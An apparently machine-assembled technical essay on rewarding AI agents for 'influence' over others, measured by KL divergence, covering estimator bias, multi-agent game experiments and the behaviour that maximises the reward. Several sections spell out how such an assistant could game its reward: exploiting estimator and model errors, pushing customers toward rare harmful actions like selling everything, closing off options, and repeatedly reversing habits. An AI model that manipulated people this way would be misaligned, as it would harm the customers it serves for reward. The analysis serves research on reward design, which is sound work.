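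The third option is to fit a model of the customer, usually from many people's records, and use it to estimate what the customer would have chosen after a different message. This needs no experiment, but it assumes that the records include everything that affected both the message and the choice. It also assumes that similar customers received different messages in similar situations, and that this customer responds as they do. Kaddour and colleagues warn that in many cases causal assumptions can't be tested with the available data, and sometimes not with any data. Even a model that predicts next month's choices very well can be wrong about the effect of a different message.

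A randomised comparison measures the change in a group's average behaviour, which can be very different from the change in an individual's. If half the customers save with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and a message makes the two halves swap habits, each customer's behaviour moves by 1.76 nats. But the group saves half the time both before and after the message, so the group divergence is zero and the assistant gets no reward.

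The true divergence between two group averages can be smaller than the average of the individual divergences but never larger, because KL divergence is convex. Dividing customers into narrower groups by age or past choices would reveal more of the influence that averaging hides, but each group would contain fewer people.

### Sampling error when nothing has happened

The simplest way to estimate the divergence is to count the choices in each group, turn the counts into proportions and put those into the formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. Suppose 50 customers get a message and 50 don't, and the message has no effect, so every customer is equally likely to choose any of three options. The true divergence is zero, but the two groups' proportions will still differ a little by chance. Because a divergence can't be negative, the resulting errors can't cancel out over many trials,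 so the average estimate will be above zero.

The size of this bias follows from two standard results. First, when two distributions are close, the divergence is about half of a sum of squared differences:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)\approx\frac12\sum_{i}\frac{(\hat p_i-\hat q_i)^2}{p_i}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ are the observed proportions, and $p_i$ is the true probability underlying both. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) tests the approximation by comparing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time with a fair coin. The approximation gives 0.08, and the exact value is 0.0823.

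The second result is the distribution of the sum. According to *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), with $B$ options and groups of $m$ and $n$ people, it follows a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by $1/m+1/n$. The mean of a chi-squared distribution is its degrees of freedom, so the estimate averages about

$$\frac12\times 2\times\left(\frac1{50}+\frac1{50}\right)=0.04\text{ nats.}$$

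*Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (2022) gives an average of 0.02 for one group of 50 when the baseline is known exactly. Half of the 0.04 therefore comes from estimating the baseline. Increasing both groups to 500 people reduces the total to 0.004.

Individual estimates vary a lot around this average. With three options, the same approximation implies that one comparison in 20 will give an estimate above 0.12 nats even when there is no influence. That is close to the crash warning's true influence in the earlier example, which was 0.130 nats measured against the marginal baseline. For one customer with six months of messages and six months without, the formula gives an average estimate of about 0.33 nats when the messages have no effect, although it is only a rough guide with so few choices.

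A different problem is that rare choices can make the estimated divergence infinite. If a customer left alone sells everything with probability 0.01, the chance that none of 50 such customers sells is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. When none of them sells, the estimated baseline probability of selling is zero, and the estimated divergence is infinite if even one person in the group that got the message sells. If the message is a real crash warning, each person in that group has a 21% chance of selling, so at least one almost certainly will. Even if the message does nothing and both groups have a 1% chance of selling, the estimate is infinite about 24% of the time.

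More data helps, but no sample size is enough for every case. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, show this with pairs of baselines that a sample can't reliably distinguish but that give very different divergences. For example, suppose half of customers sell after a message. If the baseline chance of selling is one in 10,000, the divergence is 3.9 nats; if it is one in a million, the divergence is 6.2. A baseline group of 50 would almost certainly contain no sellers in either case. Bu and colleagues prove that any estimator's worst-case error is infinite unless one assumes a limit on how many times more likely an action can become. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) independently reaches the same conclusion.

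With such a limit, the corrected plug-in estimate needs a baseline group much larger than the number of options multiplied by the limit. The result is for large numbers of options, but as a rough guide, three options and a 21-fold increase in selling give 63, so a baseline group of 50 people is too small. The required size of the other group depends much less on the limit. A bank that can study a fixed number of customers may therefore do better to put more of them in the baseline group, which it leaves alone.

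### Smoothing, bounded measures and bias correction

The usual remedy for zero counts is smoothing, which adds a small constant to each baseline count. Suppose that of 50 customers left alone, 45 keep their plan, 5 switch funds and none sells. After a warning, the counts are 35, 4 and 11. Adding 1 to each baseline count gives a divergence of 0.36 nats, adding 0.5 gives 0.50, and adding 0.1 gives 0.84. The true value for the probabilities in the earlier table is 0.463. The data are the same each time, so the assistant's reward depends heavily on the choice of constant. Smoothing keeps the estimate finite, but it can't supply the missing information about how rare selling is.

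Another remedy is to use a bounded measure such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the same counts, it is 0.083 nats with no smoothing, against a true value of 0.062. It also has a smaller bias when behaviour has not changed. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* gives this bias as one eighth of the chi-squared sum instead of half, which is 0.01 nats for two groups of 50. But the divergence is also smaller when there is a real effect, so the bias shrinks less relative to that effect. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, find that a sample size proportional to the inverse of this divergence is enough to tell two distributions apart, so halving the divergence roughly doubles the sample size that is enough. A bounded measure also changes the reward, as the earlier comparison of measures showed.

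A designer who knows the average bias can subtract it from the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) tests this for mutual information by simulating 2,000 samples of two independent variables at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. The correction brought the average close to zero but left the variance unchanged. With three options and 50 people per group, subtracting 0.04 nats makes about 63% of estimates negative when the AI has had no effect. A true divergence is never negative, so the designer might set these estimates to zero, but that would raise the average reward for doing nothing to about 0.015 nats.

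More elaborate corrections also have limits. The bootstrap estimates bias by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) recommends it for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is always finite. With KL, the average would become infinite if even one resample had an outcome that appeared in the first distribution but not the second. In *Bayesian estimation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for categorical systems* (2023), Camaglia, Nemenman and colleagues average the divergence over many pairs of distributions that could have produced the counts, weighted by how plausible each pair is. This converged faster than smoothing in their simulations, but the plausibility of a pair depends partly on assumptions made before seeing the data. They acknowledge that no method can guarantee an unbiased estimate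 for every possible distribution.

### How an influencer can exploit its own estimator

An influencer learns to do whatever makes the estimate large, and an overestimate is rewarded as much as real influence. Picking the largest of several noisy estimates is enough to produce an overestimate. Suppose the assistant tries 20 messages that have no effect, testing each on 50 customers against a separate group of 50, with the same three equally likely options. The estimates average 0.04 nats, but the largest of the 20 averages about 0.14. Training on these results would make the assistant more likely to send a message that has no effect. Retesting the message on new customers would reveal the error.

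Errors in a learned model are more persistent because the assistant can collect the same unearned reward repeatedly. Seitzer and colleagues note that the actions used to query a model have to overlap with those in its training data, or the model has to predict the effects of actions it has never seen. A language-model assistant can easily go outside the training data by writing a message unlike any the bank has sent before. If the learned model wrongly predicts that this message will make the customer sell, the assistant gets a large reward and sends more similar messages.

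The model can also be wrong about the baseline. Suppose it predicts that a customer left alone has a 0.01% chance of selling, when the true chance is 1%, and adds the difference to the chance of keeping the plan. The reward for a crash warning, measured against no contact, then rises from 0.46 to 1.42 nats, even though the model correctly predicts the response to the warning. The assistant would favour messages about selling because the model underestimates how often people sell without being contacted.

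Updating the model with the customer's real responses corrects the first kind of error, as long as the bank keeps collecting data on the new messages. It does much less to correct the second kind if the assistant now contacts every customer every month, because the model has no uncontacted customers left to learn from. The bank would have to stop the assistant from contacting a randomly chosen group of customers to find out whether a high reward reflects any real influence.

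### When the actions are sentences

A customer talking to an assistant also replies in words, and there are infinitely many possible replies. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that an exact sum over all strings is out of reach for modern language models. The standard alternative is to draw $M$ replies from the new distribution $p$ and average the log-ratio of their probabilities under $p$ and the baseline $q$:

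$$\hat D=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln\frac{p(y^{(m)})}{q(y^{(m)})}$$

This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy, and it can be negative because some sampled replies are less likely under the new distribution than under the old one. Engineers call the log-ratio for a single sample K1. A popular alternative, K3, adds $q(y)/p(y)-1$ to K1, which makes every value zero or positive without changing the expected value.

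*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes K3 as having lower variance than K1, which is why people often prefer it, but Amini and colleagues found the reverse. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the version before this training on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, K1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the error in K3's average to numerical instability. The two findings are compatible, because K3 varies little when the distributions are close but can become enormous when a sampled reply was much more likely under the old distribution. An influence reward increases as the distributions move apart, so K3 is least reliable where the reward is highest.

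Amini and colleagues' own method samples whole replies but calculates the exact divergence over every possible next word at each position, then adds up the results. Its estimates are also right on average, are never negative, and had a standard deviation of 0.11 in the same test. The method needs the full next-word probabilities from both distributions, so it works when the target is a language model.

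Most of this research uses KL divergence as a penalty, to stop a model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. In that use, an estimate can be right while its gradient is wrong, or the reverse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that when software differentiates a sampled K3 directly, it gets the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. K2, which is half the squared log-ratio, has the right gradient but the wrong value. An influencer that treats the estimate as an ordinary reward mostly avoids this problem, because the sampled words come from the target, whose network it isn't training. With a fixed baseline, any unbiased estimator gives each message the right reward on average.

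Reusing old replies is harder. To estimate what a customer would have written after a different message, the bank can reweight past replies by how much more or less likely that message would have made them. Each weight is the product of one ratio per word, so a 100-word reply in which every word is 10% more likely gets a weight of almost 14,000 and outweighs the rest of the data. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports the same problem, high variance on long sequences, in language-model training.

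The bank can't read next-word probabilities from a person. It could fit a language model to the customer's writing, but the assistant could then exploit that model's errors. The bank could instead sort replies into a few categories, such as agreeing, refusing and asking a question. This makes the simpler calculations possible again, but it misses any influence that changes a reply without changing its category. If the bank uses full sentences, "yes, sell it" and "please sell, yes" count as different actions, so an assistant could earn a reward by changing how customers phrase a decision they had already made.

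Estimating the divergence directly from word counts takes a lot of text, because a few words are very common and many are rare. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) draws two samples from the same such distribution, so any Jensen-Shannon divergence measured between them is bias. This bias is proportional to $N^{-1+1/\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of words and $\gamma$ describes how quickly frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. If $\gamma$ is 2, halving the bias takes four times as much text, compared with twice as much in the three-option example.

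Another approach turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings near each other, and estimates the divergence from distances between the embeddings. Sentence embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, one for each number in the list. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) points out that, in general, the sample needed to estimate a distribution grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In a test on simple images, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found a nearest-neighbour estimate reliable for about 6 to 15 dimensions and increasingly too low beyond that.

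Estimates based on similarity can also be far too high. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) describes an estimator that compares the variety in two pooled samples with the variety in each sample alone. If its similarity scale is so narrow that no two replies count as alike, 50 replies from each of two groups are treated as 100 unrelated items. The estimate is $\ln 100-\ln 50$, or 0.693 nats, the highest possible value, even if the two groups write the same way. If training could adjust the scale to increase the reward, it could reach this maximum without influencing anyone.

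## What artificial agents trained on the reward learned to do

Researchers first tried the influence reward in games, which avoid most of the estimation problems that come with human targets. The targets in these games are programs with a small set of actions, and a training run can last for hundreds of millions of steps. Jaques and colleagues used two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, each with five agents that learn separately and see only part of the map.

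### Two games about shared apples

In both games, an agent gets one point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. Everyone gains from a clean river, but each agent does better by leaving the work to others. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. An agent that picks every apple in a patch scores quickly, but then nothing grows there for anyone.

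Agents can also fire a beam that takes one point from the shooter and 50 from any agent it hits. The beam is an obvious way to change what another agent does, but each hit takes 51 points from the group, so a group that relied on it would be unlikely to score well.

The baseline was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a widely used learning algorithm, with each agent rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward. The first uses the target's network directly, the second rewards an agent for the influence of its messages, and the third relies on a learned model of other agents. Each version had its own control group with the same kind of network but no influence reward, because seeing what others do, or learning to predict it, might help by itself. The control groups did benefit somewhat, but the groups with the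 influence reward collected more apples.

These are the final scores for all five agents together:

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence reward | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward with a learned model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the rest of the group's. It requires the agents to see each other's rewards. Its scores come from the earlier research rather than a side-by-side trial.

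All three versions beat plain A3C in both games, and the basic version roughly doubled A3C's score in each. But no version beat inequity aversion in both games. The basic and communication versions scored higher than inequity aversion in Harvest but lower in Cleanup, while the version that used a model of other agents scored higher in Cleanup but lower in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues' claim that influence agents exceeded the previous best results is therefore true of each game separately, with a different version of the reward in each.

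It is unclear why the version with a model of other agents did so well in Cleanup and comparatively badly in Harvest. Part of the reason may be that it gives a reward only when the target is in view, which may encourage agents to stay together, while Harvest requires them to spread out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the work in Cleanup also takes place in two separate areas, and the same version got the highest score of all there.

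### A signal made of movement

Higher scores don't show how the influencers changed other agents' behaviour, so Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group, only one agent received the influence reward. The other four kept wandering while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple.

The influencer's movements therefore carried information. At one moment, it set off towards an apple that a nearby agent couldn't see. That agent could tell there was an apple in that direction, and its action distribution changed. At another moment, an agent that had been cleaning the river couldn't see whether any apples had appeared, but it could tell that none had when the influencer turned away from the apple patch. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance that honeybees use to tell each other where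 food is. The researchers saw something similar in Harvest.

Standing still helped the influencer earn the reward because, with the marginal baseline, the target has to respond differently to different actions. If the influencer had wandered all the time, its movements would have carried no information about apples, and the other agents would have had no reason to respond to them. It moved only for apples, so each choice to move or wait was informative.

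The agent also had a reason to keep its signal accurate. Walking towards an apple earned it a task reward as well as an influence reward, whereas sending a false signal would have meant walking away from apples. The savings assistant from the earlier example has no such incentive, because it gives up nothing when it sends a crash warning in a calm month.

The clearest evidence that the influence reward can lead one agent to help another comes from a third, much simpler environment. One agent starts locked in a box, and another can either open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. Agents trained with plain A3C never opened the box, while those trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. In the run that Jaques and colleagues plotted, the influence reward jumped when the box opened.

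This result is good evidence that the reward works as its formula implies. An agent in a box can do very little, so letting it out greatly changes what it does next. The result is weaker evidence that the reward favours kindness, because the most influential action available was also the most helpful. The influencer had no way to lock a free agent in, and the apples were unlimited, so the released agent took nothing from it.

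### What the messages did

In the communication version, each agent sends one symbol per step, which every other agent receives at the next step. The symbols have no meaning at first. The best groups had nine to choose from in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Each agent's network has one part that moves the agent, which learns only from the reward for collecting apples, and another that picks the symbol, which also learns from the influence reward. In Cleanup, the best results came from giving the symbol-picking part no apple reward, so the influence reward was enough to teach an agent to send useful messages.

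Jaques and colleagues checked whether the symbols meant anything by measuring how consistently an agent used the same symbol with the same action. Agents with the influence reward were more consistent than those without it. They also measured the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another's next action. It was low across all steps but high when influence was at or above its average. Unlike the consistency result, this one is partly built in. The expected influence reward for a message is the mutual information between the message and the listener's action, so finding high mutual information at influential moments is not very surprising.

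An agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of steps, with a few large spikes and long stretches in which the messages made little difference. Jaques and colleagues take this to mean that listeners responded only when a message was useful to them, which fits how the listeners learned.

The researchers also tested whether being influenced was good for the target, using 100 combinations of settings and random seeds. Agents that were more open to influence by messages tended to collect more apples themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, and neither is likely to be due to chance. If these are ordinary linear correlations, openness to influence accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

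This is the most direct evidence in the original experiments that targets benefited, and it applies only to messages. Jaques and colleagues present it as support for the idea that a message must contain useful information to be influential. But it is a correlation across agents that also differed in other ways. A network that happened to learn well might be better both at using messages and at finding apples, which would produce the correlation even if the messages contributed little. A stronger test would block the messages to some trained listeners and measure how many apples they lose.

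### How much weight the scores can bear

The published curves show the best settings found by a random search, each tested in five independent training runs with different random seeds. Picking the best of many noisy results tends to exaggerate performance. The search was equally large for the settings that all methods shared, but the influence versions had extra settings to tune, such as the weight on the reward and how slowly to phase it in. Jaques and colleagues also plotted the five best settings for each method, again with five seeds each. The influence groups remained ahead, which makes it much less likely that their advantage came from one lucky configuration.

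The label "basic" also covers two different arrangements. In Harvest, the best group had three influencers and two targets. In Cleanup, it had one influencer, and the targets were also rewarded for being influenced, as if the savings assistant's customers earned a bonus for following its advice. So the score of 190 doesn't show what happens when only the influencer is rewarded for influence.

In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues reported scores only for runs in which every agent learned to collect apples. They excluded the other runs, as earlier research had done, because an agent that collects nothing leaves more apples to regrow, which can produce a very high group score without any cooperation. Including those runs would have tended to raise the averages, so we can't assume that excluding them made the influence reward look better.

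More generally, a group total can hide individual losses. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents to value the other agents' apples along with their own. These groups had high totals but very unequal shares. In Cleanup, no group with more than 20 points had a positive score for every member. To check the influence groups, the researchers multiplied each total by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The influence groups still scored higher. This makes it unlikely that they did well by sacrificing one or two members, but the check doesn't compare what a target collected with what it would have collected without an influencer.

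The targets in these games were also unusually well protected from exploitation, because they kept learning from a reward that arrived soon after each action. Jaques and colleagues warned that influence could be non-cooperative, and added that the result could depend on the balance between task and influence rewards. Their experiments show that the reward can support cooperation when the targets learn quickly and everyone benefits from a shared resource. The experiments didn't include a game in which exploiting the targets was the easier way to influence them.

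### Attempts to repeat the result

Later tests have been less encouraging. Heemskerk's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), combined curiosity with the social form of empowerment and trained several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest. He used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) rather than the original learning algorithm, A3C, and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcomes. But PPO failed altogether in Harvest, and he hadn't tuned the settings, so the results may reflect how PPO performs in these games more than the effect of rewarding influence.

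Xiang, Cross and colleagues ran a more careful test in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023). They rebuilt the version with a model of other agents, rewarded all five agents for influencing anyone in view, and tuned the settings of every method they compared. In Cleanup, the influence reward was only marginally better than PPO with no extra reward, and about as good as ordinary curiosity, which has no social component. In Harvest, it made no substantial difference.

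In Cleanup, the best-performing groups had agents that could see each other's rewards and cared about them to varying degrees. Xiang and colleagues found that a group's score correlated strongly (0.88) with the amount of waste it cleaned, and that the best groups had divided into skilled cleaners and skilled eaters. This suggests a limit to what influence alone can do, because Cleanup rewards a stable division of labour, and once each agent keeps to its own job, it may not need to respond to the others from moment to moment.

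The main reason for caution about this negative result is that Xiang and colleagues stopped training at one million steps because of limited resources. In the original basic version, the influence reward took at least 20 million steps to reach its full weight. A short run would miss any benefit that appears only after agents have learned the basics of the game. But a method that needs hundreds of millions of steps to show an advantage is of little use where experience is hard to collect, which is partly why Xiang and colleagues chose short training.

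An indirect comparison also looks unfavourable to social influence. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares published learning curves for Cleanup, in which inequity aversion reached about 250 points after 160 million steps and social influence reached 200 after 300 million. However, the comparison uses the basic version of social influence and leaves out the version that scored 392.

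None of these studies repeats the original conditions. The public code for the games also doesn't establish whether the original results can be reproduced. The documentation in a copy by the developer timf34, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, shows results only for untuned PPO and lists A3C as untested. The strong positive results therefore come from one team and one learning algorithm, while the negative ones come from a different algorithm with less training or less tuning. It is reasonable to believe that the reward worked in the original experiments, but there is little reason to expect it to improve cooperation in general.

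Later researchers have mostly adapted the idea instead of retesting it. For example, *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward for exploration that draws on both curiosity and influence.

### Staying close to the target

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) gives an early example of what happens when there is no shared river to clean. It presents a video-game opponent, designed in the same year as the original influence reward, that was motivated partly by transfer empowerment, the largest mutual information it could create between its actions and what the player would perceive a few steps later.

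An opponent that maximized only transfer empowerment would move closer to the player, because being nearby gives it more ways to affect what the player perceives. Jaques and colleagues criticize the earlier approach because its agents "simply tend to stay near the player". They also point out that the opponent calculated its moves in a simple grid and didn't learn anything.

Guckelsberger and colleagues got much nastier behaviour from the complete design, in which the opponent also tried to increase its own empowerment and reduce the player's. The opponent blocked the player's path. When it could push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked the way out. When it could also heal, it kept the player alive in the lava with too little health to escape. These results show that an action usually meant as help, such as healing, can be used to keep control. They aren't evidence that an influence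 reward alone leads to cruelty, because they depend on the explicit goal of reducing the player's options.

The balance of power between agents also affects the outcome. Shah and colleagues studied pairs of simulated agents joined by a tendon, each trying to maximise control over its own future. Pairs of similar strength cooperated, but when one agent was stronger, a dominance hierarchy formed. This is only a related case, because the agents weren't rewarded for influencing each other, but it is relevant because the original games gave all five agents the same abilities, whereas an AI system and the person it advises may be far from equal.

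### Wanting to influence and to be influenced

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, removed the task reward. They argue that communication emerged in the original games because the task required it, and they wanted to know whether agents would seek each other out just to interact.

The study used a simulation of the perceptual crossing experiment, which psychologists originally ran with people. Two agents move around a circle and feel a buzz when they meet the other agent, a fixed object, or the other agent's "shadow", which follows it at a constant distance. All three feel the same, but both agents feel a buzz only when they meet each other, so each has to recognise the other by how it responds.

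The influence reward here was based on the mutual information between the crossings an agent caused and the ones it then felt while keeping still. A second reward, which Fernando and colleagues call impressionability, was for first feeling a pattern and then acting in a way that depended on it. Both rewards depended on a recent *increase* in mutual information, so an agent that never changed its routine would soon receive little of either.

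With both rewards, the agents spent most of their crossings on each other. With a curiosity reward instead, they showed no overall preference for each other over the objects. Removing impressionability made no difference to how often the agents met, which surprised the researchers. The agents took turns influencing each other, and an agent close enough to influence its partner was also close enough to be influenced by it. As with the game opponent, an agent could get much of the reward by staying close.

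Removing impressionability did matter once Fernando and colleagues added a task that rewarded only one of the two agents. At the start of each episode, that agent received a private signal indicating which half of the circle its partner should be in. It gained a point for every step the partner spent there and lost one for every step in the other half. The partner couldn't see the signal and got no task reward.

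The partner didn't cooperate without the social rewards. When rewards for both influence and receptiveness were added, the informed agent learned to draw its partner to the correct half by offering or withholding interaction, which the partner had come to seek for its own sake. Fernando and colleagues say that the informed agent could "manipulate/guide" its partner in this way. When both agents were rewarded only for influence, the informed agent steered its partner less well, because the partner was no longer rewarded for being receptive.

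Fernando and colleagues describe this as cooperation, and in a sense it was, since the partner earned social reward. But the informed agent, which did the steering, got all of the task reward. The results average only five runs, and each pair learned habits that the researchers don't expect to work with a different partner. The partner also lost nothing by being in either half of the circle, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the informed agent could have led it somewhere that was bad for it.

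## What behaviour earns the most reward

An influencer with complete control could give the target any action distribution. No real assistant has this power over a customer, but assuming it lets us examine what the reward encourages separately from what the influencer can achieve. Under this assumption, the behaviour that earns the most reward depends mostly on the baseline.

### The least likely choice

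Start with the no-contact baseline $q$ from the savings example, in which the customer keeps the plan with probability 0.90, switches funds with probability 0.09 and sells everything with probability 0.01. The divergence of any new distribution $p$ from this baseline splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,[-\ln q(a)]\;-\;H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the new distribution, which measures how unpredictable the customer's action is. It is zero if the customer is certain to take one particular action, and positive otherwise.

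The first part is an average of the values $-\ln q(a)$, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which belongs to the action with the lowest baseline probability. The second part, the entropy, can only reduce the total. The reward is therefore highest when the customer is certain to take the action that was least likely at baseline. The first part is then at its maximum and the entropy is zero, so the reward is $-\ln q(a)$ for that action.

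| What the customer is now certain to do | Probability without contact | KL, new from baseline | Jensen-Shannon | KL, baseline from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.036 | infinite |
| Switch funds | 0.09 | 2.408 | 0.538 | infinite |
| Sell everything | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.665 | infinite |

With the usual KL divergence, making someone certain to sell earns about 44 times as much reward as making them certain to keep. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same ranking with smaller gaps, as it did for the partial shifts earlier.

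The formula treats saving like any other action. If a customer left alone saved in only one month out of 100, making them certain to save would earn the same 4.605 nats. Whether the most rewarding change is harmful therefore depends on why the action was rare. For a customer with a sound plan, selling everything is rare because it is usually a bad idea, and making them certain to do it earns the highest reward.

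The reward also grows faster the further a customer's probabilities shift. Suppose the assistant raises the probability of selling and lowers the other two in proportion. Moving one customer all the way to certainty earns 4.605 nats, while moving ten customers a tenth of the way earns only 1.67 nats in total. A designer who wanted small changes across many customers would instead be rewarding large changes in a few.

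The optimum also depends on how finely the designer divides up the actions. If the bank counts selling by phone as a separate action, with a baseline probability of 0.001, making that action certain earns 6.9 nats. The reward can be much larger for written replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a language model rarely gives any single word zero probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. A 100-word reply in which each word had a one in 1,000 chance would earn 691 nats. An influencer with complete control over a language model would therefore make it write long, improbable nonsense.

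### Removing options

Reversing the order of the two distributions gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which has no maximum. It grows whenever an action that used to be possible becomes less likely, and it becomes infinite if that action becomes impossible. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this property in a proof about two outcomes, where the divergence goes to infinity as the new probability of either approaches zero. All three rows of the table have an infinite value in this order, because a customer who is certain to do one thing can't do the other two.

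As long as every action remains possible, the assistant earns the most reward by making the customer's usual choice rare. Once an action is rare, each further tenfold reduction in its probability earns about $q(a)\ln 10$, which is 2.07 nats for keeping the plan, 0.21 for switching and 0.02 for selling. But the assistant could earn an unlimited reward by closing the account through which the customer might have sold, because selling would then be impossible.

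*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes this order as a fairly soft restriction when it is used as a penalty. A language model loses reward for completely discarding words that are plausible under the reference distribution, but it doesn't have to match the reference exactly. For an AI rewarded for influence, the sign is reversed, so it earns reward for making someone else discard plausible options.

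### Behaviour that depends on the influencer

With the marginal baseline, it no longer matters what the customer would have done without contact. The baseline is an average over the influencer's own actions, and this limits how much any one of them can earn. If the influencer takes action $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the average must include at least that share of the response to $x$:

$$p(y)\;\ge\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,p(Y)\big]\;\le\;-\ln p(x)$$

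An action can therefore earn more each time if the assistant takes it rarely. A crash warning that the assistant sends in one month out of 100 can earn up to 4.605 nats, but the limit falls to 0.693 nats if the assistant sends it in half of all months.

The average reward over all actions is the mutual information, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of choices the customer has. With three choices, the limit is $\ln 3$, or 1.099 nats. The assistant can reach it by sending three messages equally often, each making a different choice certain. A customer who used to keep the plan nine months out of ten would now keep it one month out of three and sell everything just as often.

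If the assistant always gave the best advice for the situation, and the customer could see everything relevant to that advice, its message would never vary within a situation and it would earn nothing. To earn the reward, it has to choose its message at random or let the choice depend on something the customer can't see. Relying on hidden information can be useful, as when the influencer in Cleanup moved towards apples that other agents couldn't see. But an arbitrary signal earns just as much as an informative one if the target obeys it.

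In the original savings example, which had weaker messages, the assistant stayed silent half the time, and silence, fee comparisons and crash warnings earned 0.048, 0.100 and 0.130 nats. It can raise its average reward by sending the better-rewarded messages more often, until all three earn the same. The best mixture is about 23% silence, 40% fee comparisons and 37% crash warnings, each earning 0.090 nats. With the no-contact baseline, the assistant would send a crash warning every month and earn 0.463 nats each time.

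This version can reward an influencer for giving the target more freedom, because the limit increases with the number of choices the target has. This fits the experiment in which Jaques and colleagues trained an agent to let another agent out of a box.

### Repeated reversals

An influencer measured against the target's earlier policy can earn the reward repeatedly by changing the person back and forth. Suppose a customer saves with probability 0.9 and spends with probability 0.1, and the assistant reverses these probabilities. It earns

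$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=1.758\text{ nats.}$$

If the bank updates the baseline each month and the new habit lasts, the reward is zero from then on. But if the assistant restores the original habit, it earns another 1.758 nats. Twelve reversals in a year earn 21.1 nats and leave the customer with their original habit.

Reversing a habit earns more when the habit is more extreme. Moving between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) earns 4.503 nats each way, so the assistant gains by making the customer nearly certain of one choice before persuading them of the opposite. Gradual change earns much less. If the assistant takes the customer from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) in eight equal monthly steps, the rewards add up to 0.220 nats, one eighth of what the same change earns in one step.

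This can happen because KL divergence doesn't follow the rule for ordinary distances that going somewhere in several steps is never shorter than going there directly. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which two distributions each have a tiny divergence from a third, but one has an infinite divergence from the other.

Updating the baseline more slowly lengthens the cycle but doesn't remove it. If the bank compares each month with the same month a year earlier, the assistant can reverse the habit once a year. After the first year, it earns 1.758 nats every month, the same as with monthly reversals and a monthly baseline.

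Research on reward shaping explains why this cycle is profitable. Shaping means adding a bonus to guide an agent while it learns, and a badly designed bonus can distract it from the task. An agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal, for example, learned to ride in a loop and collect its bonus repeatedly. Wiewiora (2003) describes a form of shaping that avoids this by giving every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and paying the agent for the change in value:

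$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. An agent that returns to its starting state makes no net gain, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. For example, if $\Phi$ were the customer's probability of saving, then without discounting the assistant would lose 0.8 by lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 and gain 0.8 by raising it back. The KL reward is positive in both directions, so the two changes can't cancel. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it has the form of a difference in value.

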